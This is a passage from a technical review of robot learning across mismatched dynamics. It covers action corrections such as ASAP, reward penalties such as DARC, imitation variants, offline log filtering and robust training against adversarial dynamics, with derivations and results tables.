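If $\rho_g$ matches $\rho_t$, a policy that is optimal in the grounded simulator is also optimal in the target. The derivation assumes that some transformation can reproduce the target's dynamics perfectly.

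However, the quotient is zero divided by zero for any combination of state and action that the policy never tries. If the policy always pushes a resting cart with force 1, even a perfect match doesn't determine the effect of force 2, which the improved policy may need. Desai and colleagues warn that a grounded simulator can create false confidence in situations its data don't cover.

GARAT was tested only in simulation. With a few thousand target transitions, its policies usually performed about as well as policies trained directly in the target on a million transitions. It had the best results everywhere except on a Hopper with increased friction, where most methods did well. On a Walker and on an Ant under doubled gravity, only GARAT transferred a competent policy.

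The most realistic test used two simulators of Minitaur, a four-legged robot. Desai and colleagues chose as the target the simulator that engineers had carefully matched to the physical robot. GARAT reached over 80% of the optimal performance with 1,000 target transitions, while GAT reached at most 50% with 10,000. The comparison didn't include RGAT or SGAT, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires adversarial training and how much would come from replacing GAT's two chained models alone.

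### ASAP: correcting a humanoid's simulator

ASAP is closer to RGAT than to GARAT, and Gao and colleagues credit RGAT as the idea they built on. They already had policies that followed human motions retargeted to the Unitree G1, but the real robot followed them less accurately than the simulated one. Their method has four steps:

1. The tracking policy runs on the robot, and the researchers record the states $s_t^r$ and actions $a_t^r$.
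2. The simulator starts from a recorded state and executes each recorded action plus a correction. Reinforcement learning trains the correction, called a delta action, to bring the simulated states close to the recorded ones.
3. The correction is held fixed while the tracking policy trains further in the corrected simulator, with its original reward.
4. The robot runs the new policy without the correction.

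The corrected simulator in step 3 is

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\,a_t+\pi^\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

where $\pi^\Delta$ is the delta-action network. RGAT compares the simulated state with a forward model's prediction, while ASAP compares it with the recording itself. This removes the forward model's errors, but the correction can learn only from actions that the robot actually took.

If the simulator overestimates the strength of the leg motors, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated robot then fails at jumps that the real one can't do, and the policy has to find a movement that works with weak motors. Leaving the correction on during deployment would weaken the commands to motors that are already weak. For the heavy cart, the policy learns a force of 2, and halving that on the real cart would bring back the original error.

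ASAP also rewards small corrections, because many different changes to the actions might fit the same recording. Results were worse when this reward was too weak, and when it was too strong, the network could not match the recordings. Training the network on 1.5-second stretches of the recordings gave the most accurate replays, but one-second stretches gave the best final policies.

### Why the policy has to train again

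One might hope to skip step 3 and solve for the right action directly. If $\hat\pi(s)$ is the action that works in the original simulator, the real robot needs an action $a$ that satisfies

$$a=\hat\pi(s)-\pi^\Delta(s,a)$$

For the cart, $\hat\pi=1$ and $\pi^\Delta=-a/2$. Starting from $a=1$, repeatedly applying the formula gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct force of 2.

Gao and colleagues tried this on the humanoid, along with a version that finds $a$ by gradient descent. Both did worse than using the policy unchanged. The formula matches one step at a time, so it can't account for difficulties later in the movement. It may also produce actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the correction is unreliable. Further training can take the whole movement into account, and it produced the lowest tracking error.

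### Comparisons with other corrections

Gao and colleagues trained policies in the IsaacGym simulator and tested them in two others, IsaacSim and Genesis. They compared ASAP with system identification and with a residual dynamics model, which leaves the action unchanged and adds a learned correction to the simulator's predicted next state. The table gives the average body-position error in millimetres for four of the six combinations of simulator and difficulty.

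| Test | No correction | System identification | Residual dynamics | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis, easy motions | 140 | 127 | 168 | 125 |
| IsaacSim, medium motions | 114 | 115 | 151 | 112 |
| IsaacSim, hard motions | 148 | 165 | 137 | 129 |
| Genesis, hard motions | 175 | 186 | 190 | 129 |

ASAP has a large advantage only on the hard motions. In Genesis, its error on these motions was 31% lower than with system identification and 32% lower than with residual dynamics. The error on hard motions was 116 mm when policies were trained and run in the same simulator, so ASAP removed most of the extra error caused by changing simulators.

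System identification did worse than no correction on the hard motions, which suggests that the implementation was weak. The search tried only three values for each parameter and varied masses and controller gains by at most 5%. A wider search might have done better.

When the residual dynamics model replayed one second of IsaacSim motion, it reproduced the pose relative to the pelvis slightly better than ASAP did (an error of 21.5 mm against 22.9 mm). But its error in the body's overall position was 68.1 mm, against ASAP's 37.9 mm. Policies trained with it completed two thirds of the hard motions in IsaacSim, while ASAP's policies completed all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the residual model's worse results to overfitting and to errors that accumulate over time. Another likely reason is that a correction added to the state can produce physically impossible states, such as a foot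 below the floor, whereas a corrected action still passes through the simulator's physics.

ASAP did not improve every measure. On hard IsaacSim motions, the error in pose relative to the pelvis rose from 51.6 mm without correction to 56.5 mm with ASAP.

On the real G1, Gao and colleagues compared ASAP only with the original policy. With only the ankles corrected, body-position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm on a kick and from 159 to 112 mm on a basketball celebration that was not used to learn the correction. These reductions are useful, but the original policy also had less training, and the robot tests don't separate the effect of the correction from that of the extra training. A test in the Genesis simulator partly separates them. Further training with random noise in the actions also reduced the error there, though less than ASAP did.

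### One correction or one per type of motion

The basketball celebration shows that a correction can sometimes carry over to a new motion, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found limits to this in *From Experts to a Generalist*. They sorted 8,179 human motions into six clusters, including jumping, slow walking and standing with mostly upper-body movement. A neural network grouped the motions using body positions, foot speeds and written descriptions, so that walking in a circle could end up near walking in a straight line.

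Each cluster got its own tracking policy and its own delta-action model, trained on recordings from a real G1. Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle, because a better policy can produce better recordings. Finally, they used DAgger to train a single policy to copy all six cluster policies.

They also trained one delta-action model on all the robot data and used it for every cluster. The table gives success rates in the simulator MuJoCo:

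| Motions | Before correction | Shared correction | Separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 59.6% | 50.7% | 68.9% |
| Standing, mostly upper body | 64.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| Slow walking | 15.7% | 42.3% | 56.5% |

The shared correction helped with standing and walking but hurt jumping, even though it was trained on more data than any of the separate corrections. Jumping probably needs corrections that conflict with those for calmer motions, and a single small network may not be able to represent both. A larger network might reduce the conflict, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

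MuJoCo is an odd test of these corrections, because they came from the physical robot. Success there shows that the policies cope better with a second simulator, but not necessarily that they follow motions more accurately on the G1. There is less direct evidence from the robot. In one example, a stepping motion failed before correction, worked with visible trembling after one round, and became smooth after two.

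The final policy succeeded on 66.8% of motions in MuJoCo, compared with 33.0% for one trained without the cluster policies. The separate corrections alone don't explain this difference, which combines the effects of clustering, repeated correction and copying several policies into one. With six random groups instead of meaningful clusters, the success rate was 35.4%, so the choice of clusters mattered.

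### Work since ASAP

Son and colleagues, whose own method corrects motor torques, criticize GAT, ASAP and similar methods for tying the correction to a particular policy, task or round of data collection. A new policy may then require new recordings or a new correction. The jumping result supports this criticism, but the basketball celebration suggests that it doesn't always apply.

Recent variants try to keep the network from learning the wrong correction. *QuadVerse* (2026) describes a delta-action model for a four-legged robot that learns from about ten minutes of real movement. The simulator replays the recorded commands on a model of the actual terrain. If the simulated floor were flat, the network would treat the effects of bumps as motor errors, and its correction would be wrong on other ground. QuadVerse also limits how far the correction can change each action.

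*Contact-UAN* (2026) takes a related precaution with a humanoid by giving the correction only local information about how well the joints follow their commands, which should make it harder to memorize particular motions. The robot also records walks with varied step rates and foot heights, so the data cover different speeds and impacts.

A delta action may be unable to correct some errors. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) contrasts it with a model that corrects motor torques directly, a thousand times a second. A delta action changes only when the policy outputs a new action, while the torque model can adjust its correction between those outputs. The torque model can also represent effects that a changed joint target may not reproduce, such as a motor reaching its limit.

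According to *World Translation* (2026), corrections to actions and corrections to predicted states both assume that the robot's recent observations reveal the hidden factors affecting its movement. This assumption is reasonable for a heavy load, which changes how every joint responds, but less reasonable for a patch of foam that the robot hasn't stepped on yet.

*HumanoidNDM* (October 2026) replaces the corrected simulator with a neural network that learns to predict the real robot's next state from its recent states and actions. Because the network is differentiable, the method can calculate how a small change to the policy would affect the predicted tracking error several steps later, and adjust the policy to reduce that error. It uses only the robot's own sensors, so unlike ASAP, it does not need motion capture.

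To collect varied data safely, the method adds slow, smooth changes to the motion the robot is trying to follow, because random noise in the actions would make the joints shake. The size of these changes depends on how well the existing data cover the states and actions near the current policy.

The simulated comparison covered five motions, each with added weight, altered joint control or reduced friction. Every method that learned from the changed environment had 200 trajectories to learn from. On average, HumanoidNDM reduced errors in the position of the robot's body parts by 30% relative to the uncorrected policy, and ASAP by 23%. Rotation errors fell by 47% and 27%, respectively. HumanoidNDM's advantage was clear for walking, squatting and swinging, but not for balancing or striding, where the initial mismatch was smaller.

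HumanoidNDM has also adapted a real G1 to changes such as weights on its calves, elastic bands on its wrists and a damaged arm motor. However, the method estimates the robot's height by assuming it always touches the ground. That assumption fails during a jump, so these results don't show that HumanoidNDM could replace ASAP for the most athletic motions.

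## Penalizing transitions that the target would not produce

An action correction makes the simulator behave more like the robot, whereas *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) changes the reward instead. Its method, DARC, trains a policy in the source environment but subtracts reward for transitions that would be unlikely in the target. If a simulated robot can walk through a spot where the real room has a wall, the policy loses reward for each step through that spot and learns to go around it.

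DARC learns from a known task reward, which is the same in both environments, and has no demonstrator, so it is not an imitation method. Two later methods connect it to imitation. DARAIL keeps the task reward and imitates DARC's policy, while DYNAIL learns from demonstrations without a task reward.

### Deriving the penalty

The source and target share their states, actions, rewards and starting states, and differ only in their dynamics. A policy $\pi$ that runs in the source produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability

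$$q(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_t P_{\text{source}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

DARC compares this with an ideal distribution for the target, in which trajectories with more reward are more probable:

$$p(\tau)\propto p_0(s_0)\prod_t P_{\text{target}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The aim is to minimize $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the average of $\log q(\tau)-\log p(\tau)$ over the policy's source trajectories. The starting distribution cancels, and apart from a constant the problem becomes

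$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\sum_t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big]$$

with the correction

$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log P_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)-\log P_{\text{source}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

The last term in the sum is the usual bonus for keeping the policy random. The correction is zero where the dynamics agree and negative where a transition is more likely in the source than in the target.

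DARC doesn't need a model of either environment's dynamics, because two classifiers can estimate the ratio of the probabilities. One receives $(s,a,s')$ and estimates the probability that the transition came from the target. The other makes the same estimate from $(s,a)$ alone. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')}=\frac{P_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)}{P_{\text{source}}(s'\mid s,a)}\cdot\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a)}$$

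so that

$$\Delta r=\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a,s')}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a,s')}-\log\frac{p(\text{target}\mid s,a)}{p(\text{source}\mid s,a)}$$

Suppose the classifier that uses the next state gives the target a probability of 0.2, and the one that doesn't gives it 0.5. The correction is $\log(0.2/0.8)-\log(0.5/0.5)=\log 0.25\approx-1.39$. If both gave 0.2, the correction would be zero, because the state-action pair would be more common in the source data and the next state would add no further evidence. Using only the first classifier would wrongly penalize this second transition by 1.39, and DARC did considerably worse in tests without the second classifier.

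During training, the policy usually takes ten steps in the source for each step in the target. The target steps are used only to train the classifiers. Because there are so few target steps, the classifiers can easily memorize the data, so Eysenbach and colleagues add random noise to the classifiers' inputs. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the source steps with the corrected reward.

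### What the guarantee assumes

DARC requires every transition that is possible in the target to be possible in the source. Otherwise, the best target policy might depend on a transition the learner could never practise. The source may allow transitions that the target does not, so a simulated wheel may sometimes slip where the real one always grips. A simulator that omits a wall present in the target doesn't fully meet the requirement, because a robot can bounce off the wall only in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues nevertheless report that DARC succeeded in a test of this kind.

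Averaged over the source's next states, $\Delta r$ equals $-\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{source}}\,\|\,P_{\text{target}})$. DARC therefore in effect maximizes the task reward among policies whose total KL divergence over a run stays below some limit $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected return including the randomness bonus, $\pi^*$ the best target policy, and $R_{\max}$ the largest return of any trajectory, the guarantee is

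$$J_{\text{target}}(\pi_{\text{DARC}})\geq J_{\text{target}}(\pi^*)-4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

The stated assumption is that the returns of $\pi^*$ in the two environments differ by at most $2R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. The proof also requires $\pi^*$ to satisfy the KL limit. This does not follow from the assumption, because a policy can earn the same return in both environments through quite different transitions.

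The limit is also strict. If returns can't be negative, the bound is uninformative once $\epsilon$ reaches 1/8. Since $\epsilon$ is the total over a whole run, the divergence in a 1,000-step run must average less than 0.000125 per step.

### Where avoiding the difference is enough

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a robot arm, HalfCheetah and Ant, each with one joint disabled in the target but working in the source. In a fourth task, the target had a wall behind the HalfCheetah. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat reinforcement learning in the target while using a fifth to a tenth as much target data. However, each method had only three training runs, and continuing to train the uncorrected source policy in the target worked equally well on the arm and the HalfCheetah.

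These tasks suit DARC because the robot can succeed without the moves that differ between the source and the target. On the arm, the correction became steadily more negative while the policy trained on the task reward alone, which suggests that the policy was relying on the joint that would not work in the target. Once training included the correction, the correction rose to about zero, so the policy had found a way to do the task without that joint.

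Another test trained a simulated humanoid with only the penalty and no task reward. Every practice run in the source lasted 300 steps, even if the humanoid fell, while a fall ended the run in the target. Continuing after a fall was therefore possible only in the source, so the penalty applied to it. The humanoid learned to stay standing for nearly the whole run.

### Where the target needs a different action

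The heavier cart is a much worse case for DARC. Take the carts with random gusts again, with the light one as the source and the heavy one as the target. A one-second push of force $F$ adds $F$ to the light cart's speed and $F/2$ to the heavy cart's, plus noise of variance 1. The average penalty for the push is then $F^2/8$. Suppose the task is to reach speed 1 from rest, and the reward is minus the squared error in speed:

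| Policy | Average force | Average speed, light cart | Average speed, heavy cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the source without correction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DARC | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Best for the target | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The heavy cart needs a stronger push, but DARC weakens the push because the two carts differ less under small forces. Its policy looks nearly optimal in the source but does worse in the target than a policy with no correction. The best target policy would overshoot badly in the source, so the assumption behind the guarantee fails.

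Without the gusts, the penalty for any push would be infinite, and only a cart that stood still would avoid it. Eysenbach and colleagues say DARC's main limitation is that the source has to be random enough, which usually means adding noise to it.

Their archery example seems to show that DARC can also adjust an action. An archer practises outdoors, where the best aim is 0.8 degrees to the left to allow for the wind, and competes indoors, where the best aim is straight ahead. In their plot, the corrected outdoor reward favours aiming straight. But the plot shows the logarithm of the average of $e^{r+\Delta r}$, for which the correction is exact:

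$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[e^{r+\Delta r}\big]=\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[e^{r}\big]$$

DARC's training maximizes the average of $r+\Delta r$ instead. In their model the wind doesn't depend on the aim, so the average correction is the same at every angle, and aiming 0.8 degrees to the left would still maximize this objective.

### DARAIL: imitating the corrected policy's states

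*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this weakness by keeping the states that DARC's policy produces in the source and discarding its actions. In the cart example, the light cart reaches a speed of 0.89, close to the goal. Imitating this speed with the heavy cart would take a force of 1.78 and bring the cart to 0.89 instead of 0.44.

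Their method, DARAIL, has three steps:

1. Train a DARC policy in the source, using the known task reward and the correction.
2. Run this policy in the source and record its states, which become state-only demonstrations.
3. Train a second policy to produce the same state sequences under the target's dynamics, with a discriminator on transitions as in GAIfO.

DARAIL takes only one step in the target for every 100 in the source, so step 3 also trains the second policy in the source. It weights each transition by $w=P_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)/P_{\text{source}}(s'\mid s,a)$. Since $w=e^{\Delta r}$, two classifiers estimate this weight in the same way as in DARC. DARAIL needs the task reward in the source but collects no rewards in the target.

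If $D$ is close to 1 for the recorded transitions, and $d=-\log(1-D)$ is the ordinary imitation reward, the second policy receives

$$R=d+w\,(r-d)=(1-w)\,d+w\,r$$

At $w=1$ this is simply the task reward, and at $w=0$ it is the imitation reward. With exact weights, the average over the source's next states is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[r]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[d]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[d]$$

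The task reward counts in full here, but the imitation reward appears only as a difference, which is even higher for actions whose outcomes resemble the recording more in the source than in the target. DARAIL is therefore less of an imitation method than the three steps make it appear.

Guo and colleagues tested it in two kinds of environment. In one, a joint worked in the target but not in the source, the reverse of DARC's tests. In the other, the target had 1.5 times normal gravity. The table gives average returns, with a version of DARAIL that uses the imitation reward alone in the fourth column:

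| Test | DARC in source | DARC in target | Imitation reward only | DARAIL | Optimal in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, broken source | 6995 | 4133 | 6402 | 7067 | 8543 |
| Ant, broken source | 5197 | 4280 | 3239 | 5357 | 6183 |
| Walker, broken source | 3896 | 2669 | 2330 | 4366 | 3899 |
| Reacher, broken source | -11.2 | -26.3 | -13.9 | -13.7 | -7.2 |
| HalfCheetah, 1.5 gravity | 4897 | 653 | 2666 | 4093 | 6894 |
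| Ant, 1.5 gravity | 2170 | 1587 | 990 | 3472 | 5320 |
| Walker, 1.5 gravity | 4130 | 257 | 525 | 4409 | 4254 |
| Reacher, 1.5 gravity | -17.2 | -55.3 | -16.5 | -9.5 | -8.3 |

DARC's policies earned less return in the target than in the source in all eight tests, and the Walker lost nearly all of its return under higher gravity. DARAIL did better than DARC in every test, but imitation alone did so in only five and did worse than DARC in both Ant tests. DARAIL also earned 3472 on the high-gravity Ant, while the policy it was imitating earned 2170 in the source. The task reward must therefore account for much of DARAIL's improvement.

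The imitation reward still seems to help, perhaps by stabilizing training when the estimated weights are wrong, because using the weighted task reward alone scored lower than DARAIL in all eight tests. GARAT, the adversarial action correction method, also scored lower than DARAIL in all eight, though the gap on high-gravity HalfCheetah (3825 against 4093) was well within the spread.

The accompanying theorem bounds how far DARAIL's policy $\hat\zeta$ falls short of the best target policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

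$$J_{\text{target}}(\pi^*)-J_{\text{target}}(\hat\zeta)\leq B+\|r\|_{\mathcal D}\Big[\hat\epsilon+d_{\min}+2\hat{\mathcal R}_1+2W\hat{\mathcal R}_2+(6W+1)\Delta\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}\Big]$$

where $J$ is now the return without the randomness bonus. $B$ is the error of DARC's training in the source, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the error of the imitation training. $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance that any policy could achieve between its target state sequences and the recorded ones. The two $\hat{\mathcal R}$ terms measure how easily the discriminator can fit noise, $\Delta$ is its largest output, and $\|r\|_{\mathcal D}$ reflects how well discriminators of its kind can represent the task reward. $W$ is the largest weight, and $m$ is the amount of demonstration data.

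This replaces DARC's assumption about the best target policy with a limit $W$ on the weights. But no finite $W$ exists when the source's joint never works and the target's does, as with the broken HalfCheetah and Reacher, because some target transitions then have zero probability in the source. On the Ant and Walker, the joint failed 80% of the time, which keeps the weights at or below 5.

In practice, Guo and colleagues cap the weights at 100. With $W=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and a million demonstrated transitions, the last term in the brackets is $0.89\Delta$, so the bound is more useful for identifying sources of error than for predicting a return. The term $d_{\min}$ also reintroduces the problem that feasibility weights address, because the target robot may be unable to reproduce some of the recorded states.

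### DYNAIL: demonstrations instead of a task reward

*Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023; a different group from SAIL's) extended the classifier correction to ordinary imitation. Its method, DYNAIL, uses state-action demonstrations recorded in the source and no task reward, and the learner practises freely in the target.

This reverses the sign of the correction, because the learner now collects its data in the target. DYNAIL penalizes transitions that the learner's world produces and the demonstrator's world would not:

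$$\Phi(s,a,s')=\log P_{\text{source}}(s'\mid s,a)-\log P_{\text{target}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

A discriminator $D(s,a)$ supplies the main reward, and two classifiers estimate $\Phi$. If $q_{sas}$ and $q_{sa}$ are their estimates of the probability that the data came from the demonstrator, with and without the next state, the learner receives

$$\tilde r=\log\frac{D}{1-D}+\eta\left[\log\frac{q_{sas}}{1-q_{sas}}-\log\frac{q_{sa}}{1-q_{sa}}\right]$$

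where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\eta=0$ this is ordinary adversarial imitation.

If the discriminator and classifiers are ideal, maximizing this reward amounts to minimizing $D_{sa}+\eta D_{\text{dyn}}$, the divergence between the state-action distributions plus a multiple of the difference in dynamics. According to the earlier table for the carts with gusts, this total at $\eta=1$ is 0.25 if the heavy cart copies the demonstrated forces and 2.31 if it doubles them. DYNAIL would therefore train the cart to copy the forces, even though doubling them reproduces the demonstrator's speeds exactly.

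Like DARC, it steers the learner towards behaviour that produces the same transitions in both environments. This helps when such behaviour can reach the demonstrator's goal. It does not help when the learner has to compensate for the difference in dynamics at every step, and matching states is a better choice in that case.

The classifiers' only data on the demonstrator's dynamics comes from the demonstrations. If the learner tries something no demonstration contains, the estimate of what would have happened under those dynamics is largely extrapolation.

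DYNAIL's error bound limits how far the learned policy can diverge from the demonstrations when it runs in the source. The error grows with the dynamics mismatch that the best target policy encounters. The bound doesn't cover the policy's return in the target, which is what the user cares about. Liu and colleagues say that extending it to the target would require the reward.

The experiments compared DYNAIL with behavioural cloning, GAIfO, GWIL and three versions of AIRL, the reward-inferring method, using 40 demonstrations and 20 trials per task. All the methods learned well when an Ant imitated an Ant with the same body. With one leg crippled, the other methods fell behind DYNAIL, and the gap was wider with two legs crippled. DYNAIL also performed best on a HalfCheetah, an arm and a humanoid with disabled parts, and on a four-legged robot with low friction.

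On a HalfCheetah with a wall behind it, DYNAIL even beat a policy trained by reinforcement learning in the target with the true reward. Running backwards is easier to learn there, so that policy ran into the wall, while the demonstrations showed the imitator how to run forwards. This result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of demonstrations than for the value of the correction.

### Filtering and correcting fixed logs

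Sometimes the learner cannot practise in either environment and has only a large log of source transitions and a small log of target transitions. According to *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DARA estimates the mismatch between each source transition and the target dynamics, then adjusts the logged reward accordingly. This is essentially DARC applied to a log. Other methods delete the transitions that fit the target badly, and some repair them.

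Qiao and colleagues found that filtering by dynamics alone can discard the most useful data. They gave a learner half a million random transitions from a standard Hopper and half a million expert transitions from a Hopper with a larger head. IGDF, a filter that scores how well each transition fits the target's dynamics, kept only the random transitions, and the learner scored 39, where 100 is expert performance. When the filter also scored how good each action was, it kept some of the expert transitions, and the learner's score rose to 67.

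Their filter, DVDF, gives each source transition the score

$$g(s,a,s')=\lambda\,h(s,a,s')+(1-\lambda)\,A(s,a)$$

where $h$ measures the fit to the target's dynamics. $A$ is the advantage, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, which estimates how much better the action is than the usual choice in that state. With $\lambda=0.7$ and the better-scoring half of the data retained, DVDF improved on IGDF in 16 of 20 tests with restricted joints.

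Yan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, correct source transitions instead of penalizing them. Their method, STC, trains an inverse dynamics model on the target log and uses it to replace the action in each source transition, much as BCO fills in missing actions. Doubling the force in a transition from the light cart's log makes it valid for the heavy cart, whereas a penalty or a filter would have steered the learner away from it.

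A reward may depend on the action, for example through a charge for effort, so STC also adjusts the logged reward. A forward model of the target then checks the new action $\hat a$ by predicting its result. STC accepts the replacement if

$$\|\hat s'(s,\hat a)-s'\|^2<\lambda\,\|\hat s'(s,a)-s'\|^2$$

where $\hat s'$ is the model's prediction, and otherwise keeps the original transition. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to DVDF's.) The experiments used $\lambda=1$ or $\lambda=5$, depending on the task. At 5, the check is quite permissive, because it can accept an action whose predicted error is almost five times that of the original.

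The table gives average scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The two columns come from different tests, so scores should only be compared within a column.

| Method | Use of the source log | Yan and colleagues, 24 tests | Qiao and colleagues, 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Pools it with the target log | 28.2 | 47.5 |
| DARA | Penalizes telltale transitions | 28.0 | 47.4 |
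| IGDF | Filters by dynamics | 27.5 | 50.1 |
| OTDF | Filters by optimal transport | 34.1 | 49.3 |
| IGDF with DVDF | Filters by dynamics and value | | 58.2 |
| OTDF with DVDF | Filters by dynamics and value | | 58.6 |
| STC | Corrects actions and rewards | 43.6 | |

On average, DARA's penalty did no better than pooling the logs and ignoring the mismatch. Yan and colleagues suggest that their 5,000 target transitions were too few to train reliable classifiers, but that can't be the whole explanation. When they repeated four of the tests with 100,000 target transitions, DARA averaged 36.4, compared with 37.0 for pooling and 59.1 for STC. A penalty can only discourage the learner from using source data that doesn't fit the target, and in tests with changed gravity or limb sizes that may be most of the data.

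All the methods in the table need logged rewards, so none can learn from demonstrations alone as it stands, but parts of them could be useful for imitation. IGDF's dynamics score doesn't involve the reward, so it could also filter demonstrations. STC's check on its replacement actions could be added to BCO. DVDF's value term is harder to reuse, because without rewards there is no advantage to estimate.

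Other recent work filters at a different level of detail or doesn't filter at all. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts source transitions into clusters and estimates the mismatch in each, which makes sense if the environments differ only in some situations, such as contact with the ground. *MOBODY* (2025) argues that filtering and penalties don't allow much exploration of the target beyond its small log. It learns a model of the target's dynamics from both logs and uses that model to generate artificial transitions.

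All of these methods adapt to the particular target that supplied the data. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that policies trained across environments in this way are fragile if the dynamics change again after training, for example when the robot picks up a load.

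## Training for target dynamics that cannot be sampled

Sometimes the learner has no data from the target dynamics. For example, a robot may have to walk on untested ground or carry a load of unknown weight. The learner can still train for a set of possible dynamics $\mathcal P$, in the hope that the real dynamics are in the set or close to it.

### The average world or the worst one

Domain randomization draws new simulator parameters, such as mass and friction, for each practice run. Worst-case training instead lets an adversary choose whichever dynamics hurt the policy most. If $J_P(\pi)$ is the expected return under dynamics $P$, and $\nu$ is the distribution that supplies the random parameters, the two objectives are

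$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{P\sim\nu}\big[J_P(\pi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J_P(\pi)$$

In imitation, the reward measures closeness to the demonstrations.

Suppose a cart should move 0.5 in one second, and the policy must choose one force before observing any motion. The cart's mass is 1 in 90% of training runs and 2 in the rest. Minimizing the average squared error gives a force of 1.03, which moves the heavy cart only 0.26. Minimizing the worst-case error, regardless of how often each mass occurs, gives a force of 1.33, which moves the light cart 0.67 and the heavy one 0.33. Randomization therefore protects poorly against dynamics that are rare in training, even if the training set includes them.

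Humanoid projects commonly use randomization, but over quite different ranges. *M3imic* (2026) and *ECHO* (2026) both train a humanoid to track motions. *M3imic* shifts the centre of mass of the robot's base by up to 10 cm and pushes the robot at up to 0.5 m/s, while *ECHO* shifts the centre of mass by at most 2 cm and varies the mass of the pelvis and torso by 10%.

A single set of demonstrations may not suit every sampled environment. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* therefore uses a separate demonstrator in each of a few environments, for instance at 50%, 100% and 150% of normal gravity. The learner practises in all of them and imitates a weighted mixture of the demonstrators' action choices. In an earlier attempt, the learner practised only under normal gravity and imitated whichever demonstrator it resembled least, which made it more robust than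 ordinary GAIL but not robust enough. The drawback of the full method is that it needs a competent demonstrator for every sampled environment.

### An adversary that takes over the controls

Viano and colleagues, whose learner could practise only in an inaccurate simulator, add an opponent to GAIfO:

1. At each simulated step, the learner's action goes ahead with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise the simulator executes the opponent's action.
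2. A discriminator compares the resulting transitions with the real demonstrations.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the learner to look more like the demonstrator, and the opponent to prevent this.
4. After training, the learner's policy runs alone in the target.

Leaving out a bonus for randomness, the objective is GAIfO's with the opponent added:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_{\text{op}}}\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\rho_E}[\log D(s,s')]+\mathbb E_{\rho_{\text{mix}}}[\log(1-D(s,s'))]$$

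where $\rho_{\text{mix}}$ is the visitation distribution of the mixed policy $\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{op}}$ in the simulator. At $\alpha=1$ the opponent never acts, and the method is ordinary GAIfO. (*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) applies robust training to reward inference.)

The opponent changes only actions, but from the learner's point of view the world itself has changed. When the learner chooses $a$, the next state follows

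$$P_{\text{mix}}(s'\mid s,a)=\alpha P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\alpha)\sum_b\pi_{\text{op}}(b\mid s)\,P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,b)$$

Each opponent policy produces one such set of dynamics, so searching for the worst opponent is the same as searching for the worst dynamics in this family. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) established this equivalence for ordinary reinforcement learning. Because of it, the experimenter doesn't have to change the simulator's parameters or decide which might be wrong.

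### Which changes an opponent can represent

The family is narrower than it looks. For the real dynamics to belong to it, the real world must do what the simulator predicts at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the time:

$$P_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)\geq\alpha P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,a)$$

Under a force of 1, a simulated cart of mass 1 always moves 0.5 and a real cart of mass 2 never does, so the real cart is outside the family for every $\alpha$ above zero.

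An opponent can approximate a heavier cart over many short steps. Suppose the cart has a mass of 1, the learner and the opponent can each push with a force of at most 1, and the learner's push is applied with probability $\alpha=0.9$ at each step, with the opponent's applied otherwise. If the learner pushes with force 1 and the opponent pushes back with force 1, the average force is $0.9-0.1=0.8$, as if the cart had a mass of 1.25. If the learner pushes with only 0.5, the average is $0.45-0.1=0.35$, as if the mass were 1.43. The opponent subtracts the same 0.1 in both cases, so it behaves more like a headwind than like extra mass.

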